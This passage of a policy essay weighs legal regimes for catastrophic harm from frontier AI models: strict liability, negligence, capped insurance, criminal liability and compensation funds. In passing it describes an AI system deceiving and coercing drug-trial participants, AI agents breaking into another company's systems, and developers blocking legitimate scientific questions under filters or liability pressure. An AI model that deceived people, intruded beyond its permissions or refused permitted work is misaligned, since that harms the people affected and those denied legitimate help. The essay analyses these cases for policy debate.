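The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for US states. It declares developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, a legal category that already includes storing explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage.

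The families in the running example could sue under the bill, because 120 people died. They would not have to show that the developer was careless, or that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attacker. The 67 per cent chance that the model made the difference, which was not enough in negligence because better safeguards would probably have failed too, would be enough under the bill. With only the 29 per cent chance implied by the laboratory trial, the families would still lose, because the bill contains no presumption of causation.

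The Future of Life Institute, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because developers make their design and safety choices in private. The families also can't see the conversation logs they need to prove causation. But the bill does not require developers to keep logs, and it gives claimants no new right to see them.

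The bill also does not address whether the attacker's crime relieves the developer of liability. It bars a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, which helps only when the model itself misbehaves. The institute evidently meant the bill to cover misuse by people too, since its own example of catastrophic harm is a model helping to develop a bioweapon. But a developer could still argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. A clause like the one in the EU's product liability directive, which stops a third party's act from reducing the manufacturer's liability, would resolve the question.

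Under SB 3444, the hundredth death would have removed liability for negligence, whereas under the model bill it makes the developer strictly liable. This is more sensible but still produces odd results. In the earlier case in which the model raised the death toll from 40 to 120, a court that counted only the extra 80 deaths would find the attack below the threshold. The bill also lets claimants add up deaths from all of one developer's models over 12 months, so whether the families could use it might depend on proving that the developer's models had caused 20 unrelated deaths in that period.

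### Joint liability and open weights

The bill would make frontier developers in the same "chain of development" jointly liable. Claimants could recover full damages from any one of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. The chain includes the developer of the original model, any developer that substantially fine-tuned it, and any that released its weights, but not a rival whose separate model the attacker also used. If nobody could tell whether the attacker in the running example had relied on the hosted model or the open-weight one, the bill would not make both developers pay.

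The one exception is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. The chain also covers this, so if the open-weight model's developer had distilled it from the hosted model, the hosted model's developer would belong to both chains, and the families would not need to know which model had helped. The bill excludes very remote contributors but does not explicitly exempt a developer whose model a rival distilled without permission.

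Under the bill, a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model or any model derived from it. The foreseeability and five-year limits do not apply to hosted models. If someone used an open-weight model in an attack six years after its release, the victims would be left with an ordinary negligence claim. Even within the five years, they would have to prove which model the attacker used. The bill could therefore strengthen the incentive to release weights openly.

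### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised SB 3444, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI developers. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers impose a risk of catastrophe on other people without paying for it, and that strict liability would make them pay. He argues that courts would also find strict liability easier to apply than negligence, because judges would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a new technical field. He also thinks it would encourage more safety research, because negligence law requires companies only to adopt established precautions, whereas a strictly liable company gains from inventing better ones.

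Weil also argues that negligence claims will fail because models are opaque. A claimant may be able to prove that the developer skipped a test, but not that the test would have prevented the harm. This argument is good in a weapons case based on poor testing, but weaker in one based on missing safeguards, because a replay can test safeguards directly.

Weil adds, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence courts look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. They will find none if current science offers no way to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent supports him in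 principle, but a frontier model would be much harder to condemn than such a drug because it helps millions of people.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that general strict liability would punish developers for making useful models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into databases and steals cryptocurrency. Few people would hold the developer liable merely because the model taught well. The same is true of a model that taught undergraduate biology to the attacker in the running example.

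Strict liability could instead apply only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could identify these consistently. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is hard to say whether one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is too. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on how much risk the capability poses and what justifies releasing it, which negligence law already considers. The model bill avoids the problem by covering everything a frontier model does. It has no equivalent of SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information, so a developer could owe $1.2 billion because its model explained material from a textbook.

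The other objection is that strict liability can discourage developers from providing useful answers when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose answering questions on one area of virology brings society $100 million of benefit a year, of which the developer earns $10 million, and causes an expected $20 million of harm. Society gains overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million a year and would block the topic. A developer liable only for carelessness could provide the answers if a court would regard that as reasonable.

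Weil responds that governments should subsidise beneficial AI development directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular kind of answer. With a $50 million grant that it received whatever it did, the developer would still be $10 million better off blocking the virology questions. The grant would have to reward those answers specifically, and no government is likely to manage that across everything a general-purpose model can do.

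This objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to catastrophes, because developers would have no new reason to block most topics. The rule would still give them a strong reason to block work close to weapons research, where Anthropic's filters have already obstructed legitimate scientists.

Some proposals fall between the two positions. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. That could help the families if the hosted model had answered a plain request for help with a weapon, but probably not if the attacker had disguised the request. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes using negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

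### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the more profitable way carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion.

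Suppose the developer has $900 billion in assets. The expected damage is $10 billion if it chooses the safer release and $50 billion if it chooses the riskier one. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss under strict liability is $9 billion either way, and any extra profit would be enough to make it choose the riskier release.

Under negligence law, the developer might avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If the safer release gave it a 20 per cent chance of persuading a jury that it had done so, and the riskier release gave it no chance, the safer release would save it an expected $1.8 billion, and it would be willing to forgo up to that much profit to choose it. The model bill would leave negligence law in place but remove this incentive, because a careful developer would still be strictly liable.

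Working through the figures in another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that a negligence rule does not always solve the problem. A developer worth $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last three columns of the table give the developer's expected cost if courts always judge correctly whether it met the required standard. The expected cost is the price of the programme plus the developer's expected loss of assets.

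| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to others | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
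| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, because it prevents $800 million more in expected damage than the advanced one and costs only $150 million more. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if that is all the courts require. If the courts correctly require the comprehensive one, it chooses the basic programme, since risking bankruptcy is cheaper than complying. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability in this example only if courts require less care than they should, whereas a regulator could order the comprehensive programme.

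The problem is worst for small developers. With assets of $50 billion, the same developer would choose the comprehensive programme even under strict liability.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no reason to care about additional harm. According to Harvard College (2026), his framework combines strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

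Under the insurance requirement, a developer could not deploy a dangerous model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors agreed to set aside enough money. If the policy had to cover the entire possible loss, neither release in Ramakrishnan's example could go ahead, because no insurer could pay $1 trillion. If the policy covered less, the developer would still have no financial reason to prefer the safer release.

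The punitive damages would apply to smaller cases that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it is still able to. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

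The calculation assumes that a near miss is certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If only one such deployment in ten led to such a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but $20 billion in punitive damages for $10 million of injuries would be hard to defend. Even the original $2 billion award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process.

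Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages, and that current law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislation is the most likely way to change this. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement but couldn't override a constitutional limit.

In a weapons case, the near miss might be a small attack that injured three people. The victims would still have to prove that the model had made the difference to that attack. If they did, the punitive damages would depend on the kind of evidence an assessor uses, about how likely the model was to help someone cause a catastrophe. An attack that the police prevented might reveal just as much about the danger, but there would be no injured person to sue.

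Weil agrees that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare. Replying to comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that the scheme might lead companies to eliminate small incidents without reducing the risk of large ones. For example, a developer could block questions about common household poisons while leaving its model just as helpful to someone planning an epidemic. Weil would therefore base damages on how far the precautions that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one.

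Another proposal for dealing with bankruptcy, from an article in Lawfare, is to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what one of them can afford. Weil argued, in reply to a similar suggestion, that joint liability would increase the largest harm companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten. Four developers worth $900 billion each could pay $3.6 trillion between them, but the one choosing how to release its model would still lose at most $900 billion. Joint liability would make that developer safer only if the other three could supervise it, and careful companies would have to pay for damage caused by a careless one.

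### Liability on the nuclear model

US law has long combined a cap on nuclear operators' liability with compulsory insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers. Their liability would be strict, capped, and exclusive, meaning nobody else would be liable for the same harm. The rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have done so.

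Trout argues that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. Victims would then have more money available than under unlimited liability, because the developer would have to insure up to the cap. He also expects insurance to correct for overconfidence. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, and an insurer's premium would make them pay for those risks before anything went wrong. Insurers might also improve safety directly. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, and plant operators run their own safety institute, which once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking its warnings to the board and the regulator.

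Weil objects that a cap makes sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. The insolvency example supports his concern. With a cap of $200 billion, which Trout mentions, an insurer would expect to pay $2 billion for either release, because the $1 trillion and $5 trillion catastrophes both exceed the cap. Insurance would therefore give the developer a reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but not to make it smaller. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, victims would also receive only a fifth of their losses unless the government paid more.

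Insurers would also base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm a model causes. In the earlier comparison, Model A's developer had to pay for 60 deaths a year and Model B's for none, although Model B was twice as dangerous. An insurer would therefore charge Model A's developer about $600 million a year and Model B's almost nothing.

### Who would declare a Critical AI Occurrence?

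Trout suggests the definition might refer to the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (including CBRN weapons) and who or what was affected. He does not say who would apply it or how much evidence they would need.

Under US nuclear law, an operator cannot use certain defences if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. It looks at measurements such as radiation doses outside the plant, but no instrument can measure a chatbot's contribution to an attack.

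Most of the case would therefore depend on the choice of trigger. If the declaring body had to find that the attack would not have happened without the model, it would face the same causal question as a court. If it had to find only that the model had given the attacker substantial help with the weapon, it could decide from the conversation logs. Families would receive compensation sooner under this second trigger, but a developer would sometimes pay for an attack that would have happened anyway. The cap and the insurance make that easier to accept than under unlimited liability.

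An independent investigating body, like the one suggested earlier, would be better placed to make the declaration than an insurer or a developer, because both would lose money by making it. A nuclear plant has one operator, but the attacker in the running example used models from two companies, so the body would also have to decide how exclusive liability applies in such cases. Dividing the cost between the companies according to how much each model helped would be fairer than choosing one company, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty that exclusive liability is supposed to remove.

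### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) proposed a new corporate offence in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The offence is modelled on a British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

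Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The proposal therefore reverses the burden of proving fault but still requires prosecutors to prove causation.

It is unclear how strict that requirement is. Slabe's list of elements requires that the system "caused" the harm, but he later says the state must prove that the system caused it or materially contributed to it. The looser wording would be easier to apply to a weapons attack, where a person carries out most of the steps. Under either wording, prosecutors would ordinarily have to meet the criminal standard of proof, so evidence that would win the families' civil case under the model bill might not support a conviction.

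Slabe expects few convictions and thinks the offence would be useful mainly for changing how companies behave. A developer that had never tested its model would find it hard to prove due diligence, so the offence would give companies a reason to test and keep records. After a conviction, a court could order a company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme, which an award of damages cannot do. The offence would not compensate the families, but if the state had already proved the model's role, that could help them in a civil suit.

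### Penalties without an attack

A regulator can punish a developer for failing to assess a model even if nobody ever misuses it. This avoids the need to prove causation, and it is fair in that each company answers only for its own conduct. But the penalties in current state laws are too small to have much effect on a large developer. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Suppose a proper trial with human participants would cost a developer $5 million and delay a release by a month, which would cost another $100 million. If regulators catch half the companies that skip such trials, the penalty would have to exceed $210 million to make skipping them unprofitable.

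A power to block the release until the developer had run the trial would work better than a fine, because the developer could no longer gain time by skipping the trial. Neither would compensate victims' families after an attack. The Institute for Law & AI published an argument that SB 1047's penalties for breaking safety rules were reasonable but that developers should also be strictly liable for harm.

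### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without deciding whether anyone was at fault. The US vaccine injury programme, funded by a tax on vaccines, uses a table of injuries and time limits. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme for some AI injuries based on workers' compensation, with fixed benefit scales and officials instead of juries. The scheme would replace state tort claims for the injuries it covered.

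The vaccine table relies on medical research into many patients, and no comparable data exist for AI-assisted attacks. Legislators could still list facts that would trigger payment, such as evidence that the attacker had asked a model about the weapon and received an answer its developer's own policy prohibited. Under such a rule, the families of the 120 victims would receive payment quickly if the logs survived, but nothing if the attacker had deleted them.

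A simpler fund would cover every mass-casualty CBRN attack, whether or not AI played a part. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. Families bereaved by such an attack need the money just as much if the attacker used library books instead of AI. Congress set a precedent with the fund it created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead, who gave up their right to sue the airlines and did not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

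If taxpayers financed such a fund and it replaced lawsuits, developers would lose a reason to be careful. A flat levy on developers would not restore that reason, because a company would pay the same however dangerous its model was. The levy could instead depend on each model's assessed uplift. At $10 million per expected death, Model A's developer would pay $400 million a year for 40 expected deaths, and Model B's would pay $800 million for 80. Neither the ordinary rule of causation nor insurance based on it makes the developer of the more dangerous model pay more.

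The levy's weakness is that the assessment would have to produce a number, and if that number were as uncertain as Righetti's estimate, the levy could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Developers would also have a financial reason to find little uplift, so someone else would have to run the tests. But the levy would not depend on whether an attacker's conversations survived, so a developer could not reduce what it owed by deleting logs or releasing its weights.
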